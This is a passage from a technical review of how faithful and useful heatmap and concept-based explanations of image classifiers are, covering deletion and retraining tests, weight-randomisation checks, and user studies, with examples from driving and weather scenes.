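TCAV's vectors were no more stable. For 32 concepts, the vectors learned from the two sets had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, or an angle of roughly 85 degrees. Two vectors for the same concept were about as far apart as the average pair of different concepts in the ResNet18 that Doumanoglou and colleagues measured. This is worrying even though the two studies trained their vectors differently. Most of the vectors detected their own concept reasonably well, so a vector can evidently separate pictures of chairs from other pictures without being the direction the network uses for chairs.

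Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether a network could have used some of the concepts. They measured how well a linear classifier can detect each concept from ResNet18 features, using an average precision adjusted for how common the concept is. The median was 7.6 per cent for Broden's concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes they are supposed to explain. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, but the decomposition explained it by lower-scoring concepts: toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6). If the features barely distinguish bathtubs, it is doubtful that the network recognised the bathroom by its bathtub. These scores are not comparable with the roughly 0.8 that the original detectors reached, because average precision depends heavily on how rare a concept is in the test.

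"Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations" recommends explaining a model with photographs similar to its training data, and using only concepts that are easier to detect than the class being explained. It also suggests using no more than 32 concepts, because people in its study recognised fewer of the concepts in a picture as the list grew. For a driving classifier, the photographs should therefore be labelled street scenes from a car's viewpoint, not the pictures of bedrooms and sheep in the Broden dataset.

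### What a residual of 40 per cent means

In the living-room example, the residual is larger than any named concept. The named concepts account for a net 60 per cent of the score, but this doesn't mean that 60 per cent of the network's reasoning is understood. The residual is also a net figure, so its 40 per cent could combine unnamed evidence equal to 90 per cent of the score in favour of the class and 50 per cent against it. The named 60 per cent is informative only if the names are accurate. A decomposition of a topiary garden convincingly gives 21 per cent to "hedge", but it also gives 6.6 per cent to "tail" and 4.5 per cent to "sheep".

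The unnamed residual can also decide the label. If the living room scored 10 and a bedroom 9, the residual would contribute about 4 to the winning score, four times the gap between the classes. "Wall" would contribute 2.5, but it probably supports the bedroom about equally, so decomposing the difference between the two scores would be more informative here too.

Across scene classes, the mean residual for ResNet50 was 65.9 per cent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues take this to mean that most of the network's behaviour lies outside their 660 concepts, but they don't define the percentage precisely. If it is the length of $\mathbf{r}$ relative to that of the class weights, the residual accounts for only 43 per cent of the squared length. Vielhaben and colleagues use the squared length and add concepts until they cover half of it, which leaves a remainder of 71 per cent by length. The two methods'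 figures are easy to misread when compared.

A large residual is still useful because it has its own heatmap. If the heatmap is bright on one part of the image, someone can look there for a missing concept, add it to the list and check whether the residual shrinks. A residual spread evenly over the image, like the dull colours in the rain example, points to lighting or style. Some of the residual may never be named, because a network can use features that match no human concept.

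### Street scenes

The closest work on driving images changes the network instead of explaining an existing one. In *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele worked with PSPNet on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street photographs. They inserted a layer with 70 channels and trained each channel to detect one concept, such as a wheel, a car window or a material like brick or glass. They then retrained the layers after it to use only those 70 channels as input.

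With the new layers, the network segmented street scenes about as well as before. How well single channels matched single concepts was scored from 0 to 1, and the score for parts of objects rose from under 0.1 to over 0.3, although that test used only 11 coarsely labelled images. A second version learned its channels without concept labels, so people have to work out what each channel means. In both versions, the explanation applies to the altered network. The task was segmentation, where the labels are themselves objects, whereas a bottleneck for "rain" or "dangerous" would need concepts that describe conditions and relations.

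*Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023) builds a concept bottleneck for automated driving from sentences about traffic, weather, highways and cities. Some of the sentences were written by GPT-3.5, and others come from descriptions of NuScenes scenes. Sentences can express concepts such as "workers on the street", which a list of objects cannot.

Few studies have applied concept vectors to classifiers that label whole driving scenes, and none appears to have broken such a classifier's class score into named concepts. The stress research used only heatmaps and object categories. *Predicting Driver Self-Reported Stress by Analyzing the Road Scene*, for example, found that tunnels, guard rails and bridges, all typical of highways, were over-represented at medium stress. TCAV could test whether the classifier responds to guard rails in particular or to highways in general.

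The accident-hazard classifiers of Bustos and colleagues would be especially easy to decompose. They are ResNets, so the sums would be exact, and they share the same features, so one set of concept vectors would work for all three cities. Differences between the cities would appear as different coefficients. Because there are only two classes, it makes sense to decompose the weights for "dangerous" minus those for "safe". That would show whether people and sidewalks push a street towards "dangerous", and how much of the hazard score the named concepts don't account for.

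## Tests of whether a heatmap is faithful

Object lists and concept decompositions both start from a heatmap, so its errors carry over to them. Researchers can't directly observe what a network used, so they test faithfulness indirectly. If a heatmap is faithful, removing a bright region should lower the class score, and scrambling the network's weights should change the map.

### Deleting the brightest pixels first

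Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the two most popular tests, deletion and insertion. For deletion, software ranks the pixels by their heatmap values, sets the brightest batch to zero, runs the network again and records the probability of the class. It repeats this until the image is blank. If $p_k$ is the probability after $k$ of $K$ equal steps, the deletion score is the area under the curve:

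$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}.$$

A low deletion score is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and first restores the pixels that are brightest in the heatmap, so a high score is good.

Suppose we divide a photograph of a rainy street into quarters and delete them one at a time. In the heatmap's order, from most to least important, the probability of rain falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and then to 0.1, where it stays. The area under the curve of probability against fraction deleted is 0.25. In the reverse order, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and the area is 0.70. The heatmap's order gives a much smaller area because the quarters that the probability depends on most are deleted earlier.

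On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.123 for deletion and 0.677 for insertion with ResNet50, and 0.109 and 0.615 with VGG16. RISE, the heatmap method introduced in the same paper, did better on all four, with 0.108 and 0.727 for ResNet50 and 0.098 and 0.666 for VGG16. It darkens random parts of the photograph thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probable:

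$$L_p = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[H]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(X\odot H^n)\,H^n_p,$$

where $H^n$ is the $n$th mask, $\mathbb{E}[H]$ the average mask value and $f$ the probability of the class. RISE needs only the network's output. For ResNet50, however, it took 8,000 passes per heatmap, which would be more than five minutes at the 25 frames a second of the small weather network. It also had an advantage in the deletion test, because both RISE and the test remove pixels by setting them to zero.

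ResNet50, the more accurate network, had better insertion scores than VGG16 but worse deletion scores, although Petsiuk and colleagues describe the scores as better for ResNet50. VGG16 may have had better deletion scores because it loses confidence faster when any part of a photograph is missing. The scores are therefore useful for comparing heatmaps of one network, but not for comparing networks.

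*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps do better on the deletion test and more spread-out maps do better on the insertion test. It prefers deletion because the first altered images are still close to the original. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score. A single score is convenient, but it hides any disagreement between the two tests.

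These tests also favour small objects, which is a harder problem for weather. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of scene classification in satellite and aerial images, explains why. Removing the first few segments hardly lowers the probability of a class that covers most of the image, because plenty of evidence remains, but it immediately lowers the probability of a class that covers a small region. A perfect heatmap for rain could therefore score worse than a mediocre one for a traffic light.

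Average drop, introduced with Grad-CAM++, shows the network only what the heatmap highlights. If $p_n$ is the probability for the $n$th full photograph and $p'_n$ the probability after multiplying the photograph by its heatmap, then

$$\text{AD} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,p_n-p'_n)}{p_n}.$$

A companion measure, increase in confidence, is the percentage of photographs for which $p'_n$ is higher than $p_n$. A heatmap that equals 1 everywhere explains nothing, but it gets a perfect average drop of 0 because it leaves the photograph unchanged. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a deliberately absurd method called Fake-CAM that outperforms leading methods on existing measures.

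Pham describes one response, a score that combines average drop with complexity and coherency. Complexity penalises maps that cover too much, and coherency rewards maps that contain all the relevant features. Grad-CAM scored 76.4, Grad-CAM++ 76.3 and Score-CAM 78.6. The combined score rules out maps that are bright everywhere, but a compact map can still be wrong.

### Why a blank patch distorts the score

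Removal tests rely on the assumption that the probability falls because evidence was removed. It may instead fall because the network responds to the blacked-out patch itself, since a street image with such a patch is unlike anything in the training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68 per cent accuracy to 0.5 per cent on the altered ones, while a ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

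They also made an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining the model, accuracy still fell quickly, so a completely wrong explanation looked fairly good.

The fill can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region restored on a plain background may look like a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred image. Similarly, a grey fill might look like fog, so deleting the heatmap's brightest regions from a foggy photograph could raise a weather classifier's fog score even if the heatmap had found the right regions.

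In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 heatmap methods on a ResNet50 with 11 fills for the hidden pixels. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the fill. The insertion ranking was more stable, but about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images that were unfamiliar to the network, as measured by their distance from the nearest training image in feature space. Stability is therefore a poor reason to trust insertion, since the ranking may mostly reflect how quickly each method restores a picture the network recognises.

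The ranking of heatmap methods depends on what replaces the removed pixels, even in a linear model, where the score is the sum of every pixel's value times its weight. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by the weight times the value, while adding random noise changes it by an amount that depends on the weight but not on the value. A dark pixel with a large weight therefore matters little when pixels are set to zero and a lot when noise is added. Picard and colleagues prove that different heatmap methods are optimal in the two cases.

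None of the usual fills both removed the information and kept the image familiar. The team instead generated an image that makes all inputs to the network's last layer zero, and used it as the fill. This is a better compromise, but each network needs its own fill.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested CAM methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They ran the deletion test with three fills and with attention masking, which makes the transformer leave out a patch, so no fill is needed. Lower scores are better.

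| Heatmap | Black | Image's darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

With a black fill, a random heatmap did about as well as the real ones, but attention masking clearly distinguished the random heatmap from the real ones. The fill also affected whether Grad-CAM ranked above or below Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention across layers using gradients.

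Grad-CAM beat HiResCAM in every column. The mathematical case for HiResCAM rests on a proof for convolutional networks with one fully connected layer, which does not cover this transformer, so the result does not contradict it. Grad-CAM's maps were also more diffuse in the malignant example, and smooth maps can score well on removal tests for reasons unrelated to the network. The classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time, so the comparison is worth repeating on a more accurate one.

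### Removing a pedestrian

Inpainting uses a generative model to replace a region with content that fits its surroundings, so the edited image has no obvious hole and still looks like a street.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels a frame dangerous, with a "safe" score of 0 and a "dangerous" score of 3.0. The heatmap averages 0.8 on a pedestrian and 0.2 on a patch of road of the same size and shape. The patch is at least two heatmap cells away, so the bright area over the pedestrian doesn't spread into it. We paint out the pedestrian, record the score, restore the frame, and do the same with the road. For comparison, we repeat both edits with a plain grey fill.

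| Region | Heatmap value | Fall after inpainting | Fall after grey fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Equal area of road | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The falls in score have the same order as the heatmap values with both fills, which supports the heatmap. Covering the pedestrian with grey lowers the score by 2.0, but much of that fall may occur wherever a grey patch is placed. The road patch is essential for correcting for this effect, and subtracting its fall leaves 1.1 for the pedestrian with either fill.

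If inpainting the road had also lowered the score by 1.2, the editing itself would be the likely cause, and the test would provide little evidence about the heatmap. If inpainting the road had lowered the score clearly more than inpainting the pedestrian did, the heatmap would have ranked the two regions wrongly.

Inpainting replaced the road with more road, so the fall of 0.1 does not prove that the network ignores the road. Picard and colleagues give a similar example, in which a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it. Inpainting the snow produces more snow, so the evidence remains in the image. To test whether the road matters, one would have to replace it with something else, such as grass, which would again make the image unfamiliar to the network.

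The edited frames are also worth inspecting, because the generative model may leave the pedestrian's shadow or paint in a cyclist. Running the segmentation network on each edited frame would catch some of these mistakes.

The class score is better to record than the probability. In this frame, removing the pedestrian lowers the score by 1.2 and the probability of "dangerous" from 95 to 86 per cent. If the score had started at 8, the same fall would have lowered the probability only from 99.97 to 99.89 per cent, and the pedestrian would have seemed irrelevant.

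One frame is weak evidence, since a random heatmap would rank two regions correctly half the time. A better test would use several hundred frames with several road patches in each, and check how often the heatmap's ranking of the patches matches the ranking of the drops in class score when each patch is masked.

### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues dealt with unfamiliar images by training new networks on them, in a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They ranked the pixels of every training and test image by heatmap value, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch five times for each setting. If the heatmaps had the highest values at the important pixels, the new networks should be much less accurate.

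Three popular methods, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. The study did not include any CAM method. Two later papers, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), tested Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and found it among the best methods.

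In the 2021 paper, the researchers suspected that Grad-CAM did well because its maps are smooth. When they smoothed their own method's maps, their method did about as well as Grad-CAM.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, support that suspicion. They compared two ways of choosing which pixels to remove, neither of which used the network. On photographs of 200 bird species, a retrained network reached 71 per cent accuracy after they erased a random half of the pixels, but only 28 per cent after they erased one random rectangle of the same area. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, while a solid block can hide the whole bird. The test therefore favours any method that produces compact bright regions.

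They then blurred the heatmaps of various methods, or spread out their local maxima. Neither operation uses the network or the photograph, so neither can add information about what the network used. Yet the score improved in 150 of 162 comparisons. The effect on Grad-CAM was inconclusive, probably because its maps are already coarse. Grad-CAM's good results with ROAR are therefore weak evidence that it is faithful.

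Retraining has two other drawbacks. The heatmap explains the original network, but the test measures a new one, which can learn to use evidence that the original ignored. If a rain classifier relies on wet roads, and a network retrained without them relies on wipers instead, accuracy may hardly fall even though the heatmaps were right. The test also takes a lot of work. Hooker and colleagues had to create 540 modified datasets for theirs.

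Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw. The shape of the removed region can reveal the class. Suppose the heatmaps for tunnels always cover the upper half of the picture. After removal, every tunnel photograph has a blank upper half, and the new network can learn that a blank upper half means "tunnel". Its accuracy then stays high, which wrongly lowers the heatmaps' score.

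Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed region hard to recognise by estimating each missing pixel from its neighbours and adding a little noise. With this fill, they found that they could skip the retraining without significantly changing the results, which cuts computation by up to 99 per cent. ROAD is probably the more practical choice for a driving classifier, but it still gives smooth maps better scores. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring or spreading the maps improved the ROAD score in 154 of 162 comparisons.

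### Scrambling the network's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a more basic requirement, that a heatmap should depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In a second check, they trained a network on shuffled labels so that it could not learn real features of the classes. A heatmap that barely changes in these checks mostly reflects the photograph, as an edge detector's output does.

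Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed the randomization test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps changed little when the weights in the later layers were randomized. The sharp outlines that make Guided Grad-CAM attractive come largely from edges in the photograph.

The rain example shows why Grad-CAM passes. Its heatmap is 4 in the sky and 1 at the reflections. If scrambling changes the weights from 1 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.9, these values become 0.8 and 1.8, so the brightest cell moves from the sky to the road. Eigen-CAM would fail this step because it ignores the last layer.

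Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that it depends on them correctly. Grad-CAM passes, yet it marked regions that the network with the blind zone could not use. Even a method that draws random noise, and redraws it whenever the weights change, would always pass.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that uninformative maps can easily score high on the check. They also found that feature maps with large values tend to keep a strong influence on the output after the layers above them are randomized, so even a faithful heatmap should change only to a limited extent. In the rain example, the two cells with no activity stay dark whatever the last layer's weights are. A method whose heatmap changes more under scrambling is therefore not necessarily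 better.

The check is still useful for rejecting a method that hardly depends on the network, but much less useful for choosing between methods that pass.

### Small changes to the photograph

*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, by Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, describes a test that adds the same constant to every pixel and adjusts the network's first layer to cancel it. The original and adjusted networks then do the same calculation from the first layer onwards and give the same output. Several heatmap methods still produced different maps for the two networks.

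Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that this test did not target CAM methods. Grad-CAM should pass it because Grad-CAM uses only the later feature maps and their gradients, which are identical in the two networks, except perhaps near the edges, where software pads the photograph with zeros. Methods that multiply by the pixel values are the most likely to fail.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered photographs too slightly for a person to notice. The predicted label stayed the same, but the heatmaps changed substantially. The study did not specifically examine CAM methods. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say that people can tune a model to produce misleading Grad-CAM heatmaps.

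An unstable heatmap can still be faithful. If a tiny change to the image leads the network to reach the same label from different evidence, a faithful map should change too. A map can also stay the same when the predicted label changes. Selvaraju and colleagues made VGG-16 classify a photograph of a dog and a cat as an "airliner", but the maps for the two animals stayed in place.

Driving videos offer a natural version of this test. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same street, so a heatmap that shifts from a parked car to a tree between them needs an explanation. If the class score or the underlying feature maps also changed sharply, the network may be unstable; otherwise, the heatmap method is the more likely cause.

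### Planted evidence

The most direct test is to build a case where the right answer is known in advance. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of such tests, explains that most measures allow only a rough comparison of methods, because there is usually no correct heatmap to check against.

The blind-zone experiment is the clearest example for CAM methods. However, it cannot show whether a map is right outside the blind zone, because a completely blank map would get a perfect score.

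Planting positive evidence is harder. Researchers could paste a small logo into every rainy training photograph and check whether the heatmap for rain highlights it. But they would first have to confirm that the network uses the logo, for instance by adding it to photographs of dry streets and seeing whether the rain score rises. The network may have learned to use both the logo and the wet road, in which case a heatmap that highlights both is correct. Kim and colleagues took a similar precaution in their experiment with captioned pictures by testing the networks without the captions.

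The logo must also not be much smaller than a 32-pixel heatmap cell, or the test would mostly measure the coarseness of the grid. Success with a logo may not carry over to rain, because a logo is in one place and the evidence for rain may be spread over the whole street.

*XAI-Units* also mentions measures that use 2×2 grids of images. A grid suits weather, which has no bounding box in a single photograph, because it gives each kind of weather a known region. One could combine images of a rainy, a snowy, a foggy and a sunny street and check whether the heatmap for rain lies in the rainy quarter. This test would not show whether the heatmap is right within that quarter, and the network was not trained on pictures with four kinds of weather.

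### Finding the object is a different test

Localisation scores compare a heatmap with a box or outline that people drew. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside the object's box. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) rightly lists localisation separately from measures of faithfulness, but papers often report the two together as if they measured the same thing.

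Pointing tests can rank methods differently from deletion and insertion tests. With ResNet50, CAM pointed to the object in 90.6 per cent of cases on PASCAL VOC, and RISE did so in 88.9 per cent. On COCO, whose photographs are more cluttered, the figures were 58.4 and 55.6 per cent. RISE had nevertheless beaten Grad-CAM on deletion and insertion, and Grad-CAM is equivalent to CAM in a standard ResNet50. The tests used different photographs, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but a method that is better at pointing to objects is not necessarily more faithful.

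A low score is also ambiguous, because a faithful heatmap scores lower whenever the network relies on an object's surroundings. *Position* (2026) cites a chest X-ray benchmark in which seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, did significantly worse than radiologists. The heatmaps may have been unfaithful, or the network may have relied on something other than the disease.

### How far the measures agree

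*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises early work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly with each other, and that the best method on one measure was often the worst on another.

Tests of faithfulness have not improved much. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* reports that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually rank explanation methods differently. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) examined a measure that checks whether deleting the relevant pixels lowers the network's output, and found that it could not distinguish real heatmaps from random ones. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) reports a somewhat more positive result, that measures of the same property mostly ranked the methods alike, although the rankings changed between scenarios.

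Some of the disagreement between tests comes from poor measurement, such as a badly chosen fill. But Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that some would remain even with perfect measurement, because the word "faithful" does not fully define a test. A researcher must still choose which altered images to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the network, and how to combine the results.

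Three existing measures can provably rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of them, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, are easy to apply to images. Sufficiency measures whether the score stays high when only the highlighted region is kept. Comprehensiveness measures whether the score falls when that region is removed.

Suppose a rain classifier adds 0.6 to its score if it detects puddles, moving wipers, or both, and another 0.3 if it detects a grey sky. A photograph showing all three gets a score of 0.9. One heatmap of the photograph highlights only the puddles, and another highlights only the sky.

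| Highlighted region | Score with only this region | Score without this region |
|---|---|---|
| Puddles | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Sky | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The puddles rank higher on sufficiency because they preserve most of the score on their own, more than the sky does. The sky ranks higher on comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the score, while removing the puddles changes nothing if the wipers are still there. Both rankings are correct, because being enough for most of the score is different from being necessary for the full score.

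This kind of redundancy must be common in driving scenes, where wet roads, wipers, headlights and umbrellas tend to appear together. The choice of measure should therefore depend on what someone wants to conclude. Removing the pedestrians from a street tests whether the network would still classify it as dangerous. Keeping a pedestrian and changing the rest of the scene tests whether the pedestrian is enough for the network to classify almost any street as dangerous.

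*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. This is sensible if the measures have different weaknesses. Deletion, ROAR and ROAD can all depend on the shape of the removed region, so agreement among them is weaker evidence that a heatmap is faithful than agreement between one of them and a planted-evidence test.

### Tests in driving studies

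Among the driving studies described earlier, those by Shi, Li and colleagues include removal and retraining tests. Their use of added red circles is close to a planted-evidence test.

Some studies measured properties other than faithfulness. Shi, Khademi and van Gemert compared training runs, which tests stability. In *CROCODILE*, the object shares are closer to a measure of localisation, and the driver ratings are closer to a measure of plausibility. Ouattara and colleagues judged their weather heatmaps by eye.

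*An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) scores how well a network's reasons agree with human ones. The network was trained on BDD-OIA, a dataset that labels driving images with four actions, such as stopping or turning left, and 21 reasons, such as a red light or a pedestrian in the way. The paper's Joint F1 score gives credit only when the network gets both the action and a matching reason right. It allows 33 combinations of action and reason, so "traffic light is green" can be a reason for moving forward but not for stopping.

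This test checks whether the network can predict the reason that a person gave, although Hosseini Azad and colleagues present it as a check that the network makes correct decisions for the right reasons. The part of the network that predicts reasons receives the chosen action as an input, so its prediction comes after the decision and cannot have caused it. A network could stop because the car in front has its brake lights on, then correctly report a red light because the two usually occur together. A better test would be to paint out the red light and check whether the network still stops.

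## Whether heatmaps help people judge a classifier

A heatmap can pass every faithfulness test and still not help the person looking at it. Researchers usually measure usefulness by comparing people who see heatmaps with people who don't, on tasks such as predicting the network's answer, spotting an error, choosing the better of two networks or noticing that a network relies on something irrelevant. The best-known experiments are several years old and used older networks, but newer results largely agree with them.

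### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two user studies for the paper that introduced Grad-CAM. In one, 43 online workers saw a visualisation for one of two objects in a photograph and had to say which object it showed. They were right 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with Guided Backpropagation. In the other, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and AlexNet for images that both networks had classified correctly, and rated how much more reliable one network seemed than the other on a scale from −2 to 2. The average rating favoured VGG-16, the more accurate network, by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

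The second result is weaker than it sounds. Randomising a network's later layers barely changes the pictures from Guided Backpropagation, yet those pictures produced most of the same preference for VGG-16. The workers may simply have trusted whichever network had the neater pictures. They also never saw a wrong prediction, so the study cannot show whether heatmaps help people catch one.

The paper's doctor and nurse example is more convincing. The team trained a VGG-16 to tell the two professions apart, using the top 250 image search results for each. It did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82 per cent on the test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. The team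 added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, and the retrained network scored 90 per cent on a more balanced test set.

The heatmap was only one step in this diagnosis. The low test score had already given the team a reason to look for a problem. The heatmap highlighted faces, which suggested a hypothesis, and counting men and women in the training images supported it. The example doesn't include a comparison with people working without heatmaps, who might have found the same bias by sorting the misclassified photographs by sex.

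### Spotting a wrong answer

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to decide whether a ResNet-34's label for a photograph was right. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, a heatmap from another method, or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One group saw a map from a separate network that finds the most noticeable object in a picture without using any information from the classifier.

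On ImageNet photographs, two thirds of them misclassified, people judged the classifier correctly 72.44 per cent of the time with the confidence score alone and 72.58 per cent with Grad-CAM as well. They were right 72.06 per cent of the time with the map that ignored the classifier and 76.08 per cent with the similar training images. On photographs of dog breeds, which most people find hard to tell apart, they were right 60.56 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM and 61.71 per cent with only the confidence score.

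The heatmaps seemed more helpful when Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the unmanipulated ImageNet photographs to match how often easy and hard cases occur. Software that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.79 per cent of the time, people with the confidence score 84.79 per cent, and people with heatmaps up to 88.77 per cent. But people shown the map that did not depend on the classifier also beat the software by at least six points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from drawing people's attention to the main object, which helps them recognise it, rather than from information about the network.

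Machine-learning researchers also scored lower with Grad-CAM. The five who used it averaged 68 per cent, while the six who used similar training images averaged 76.67 per cent, but these groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four explanation methods on 950 people, 50 for each combination of method and task. Participants shown Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds believed 72.4 per cent of the network's correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of its wrong ones. At these rates, if a network were right 90 per cent of the time, 9.3 per cent of the predictions people accepted would be wrong, compared with 10 per cent if they accepted everything. They would also reject more than a quarter of the correct predictions.

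*HIVE* describes this as confirmation bias. But the study had no group without explanations, so it shows that heatmaps failed to stop people from believing wrong answers, not that heatmaps caused the belief. Nguyen and colleagues included a group without explanations, and found that explanations tended to make people accept wrong labels for dog photographs that had been subtly altered to fool the network.

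In a harder task, Kim, Meister and colleagues showed people heatmaps for four possible classes, without the class names, and asked which class was correct. For birds, people chose correctly 71.2 per cent of the time when the network's prediction was right, but only 26.4 per cent when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. The heatmaps evidently carried some information about which class the network favoured, but this doesn't help people identify the correct class when the network is wrong.

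The most recent evidence comes from a medical study without human participants. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two chest X-ray classifiers at one hospital and tested them there and at two others, with 303,768 decisions per model. They measured how much of each heatmap fell on the relevant part of the chest, relative to that part's area, and checked whether this helped predict errors beyond what the model's confidence already predicted. Adding this measure improved the error detector's score (the area under its curve, where 1 is perfect) by at most 0.011. For the convolutional network, heatmaps concentrated on the right anatomy went with correct answers at one hospital and with errors at another. A rule such as "trust the prediction if the heatmap is in the right place" therefore looks unsafe,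 though a radiologist might still see something in the maps that this measure missed.

### Heatmaps that people like

Kim, Meister and colleagues found that explanations hardly helped participants recognise a network's mistakes, but participants still valued them. The researchers asked how much more accurate a network without explanations would have to be before participants preferred it to one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for identifying birds and 10.9 for a high-risk use, with scene understanding for autonomous driving as the example. Taken literally, people would accept a much less accurate driving system in return for explanations.

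People's ratings of heatmaps do not measure how useful the maps are, but studies still often collect them. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether each map gave enough information to understand the classifier's decision and whether they trusted the classification. Greater trust is an improvement only if people trust correct classifications more, but not wrong ones.

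Tests of whether people can read a heatmap are more objective, but they don't assess the network either. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people which of two objects a heatmap pointed to, much like the early Grad-CAM study. *Feature CAM* (Clement, Yang and Cheng, 2024) asked 25 students to match a heatmap to the right photograph from a small pool. They succeeded 48 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM-style maps and up to 96 per cent when the maps also contained edges from the photograph. The edges made the photograph easier to recognise, but they came from a separate edge detector and added nothing about the classifier's reasons.

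### Learning to predict the network

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a stricter test. In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs with the network's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without heatmaps, so they had to learn a rule about the network and couldn't just read its answer off the map. The study had 1,150 participants across three tasks, and the table gives their accuracy after the last session.

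| Task | No explanation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, where the network relied on the background | 62.9% | 84.1% |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 82.4% |
| Kit fox or red fox, where the network was often wrong | 58.8% | 54.1% |

The first result is the strongest evidence in this literature that heatmaps can help people understand a classifier. Nobody told the participants to watch the background, yet those who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps learned to predict the network's answers far better than those who saw only the answers. Grad-CAM's advantage was not statistically significant for the leaves, although three other heatmap methods did help, and no method helped with the foxes.

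Colin and colleagues examined the heatmaps to explain when they help people. Scores on the deletion test did not predict which methods helped, and the complexity of the maps did not explain the failure on foxes. The similarity of the highlighted regions in the two classes was a better predictor. In the husky task, a highlighted patch of snow makes the network's rule almost obvious. If the map highlights a fox's ears, the person still has to work out whether the network responds to their shape, size or colour, because both kinds of fox have ears. The data cover only three tasks, which could differ in other ways, but the explanation also fits the dog breeds in Nguyen and colleagues' study.

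### Cues that nobody mentioned

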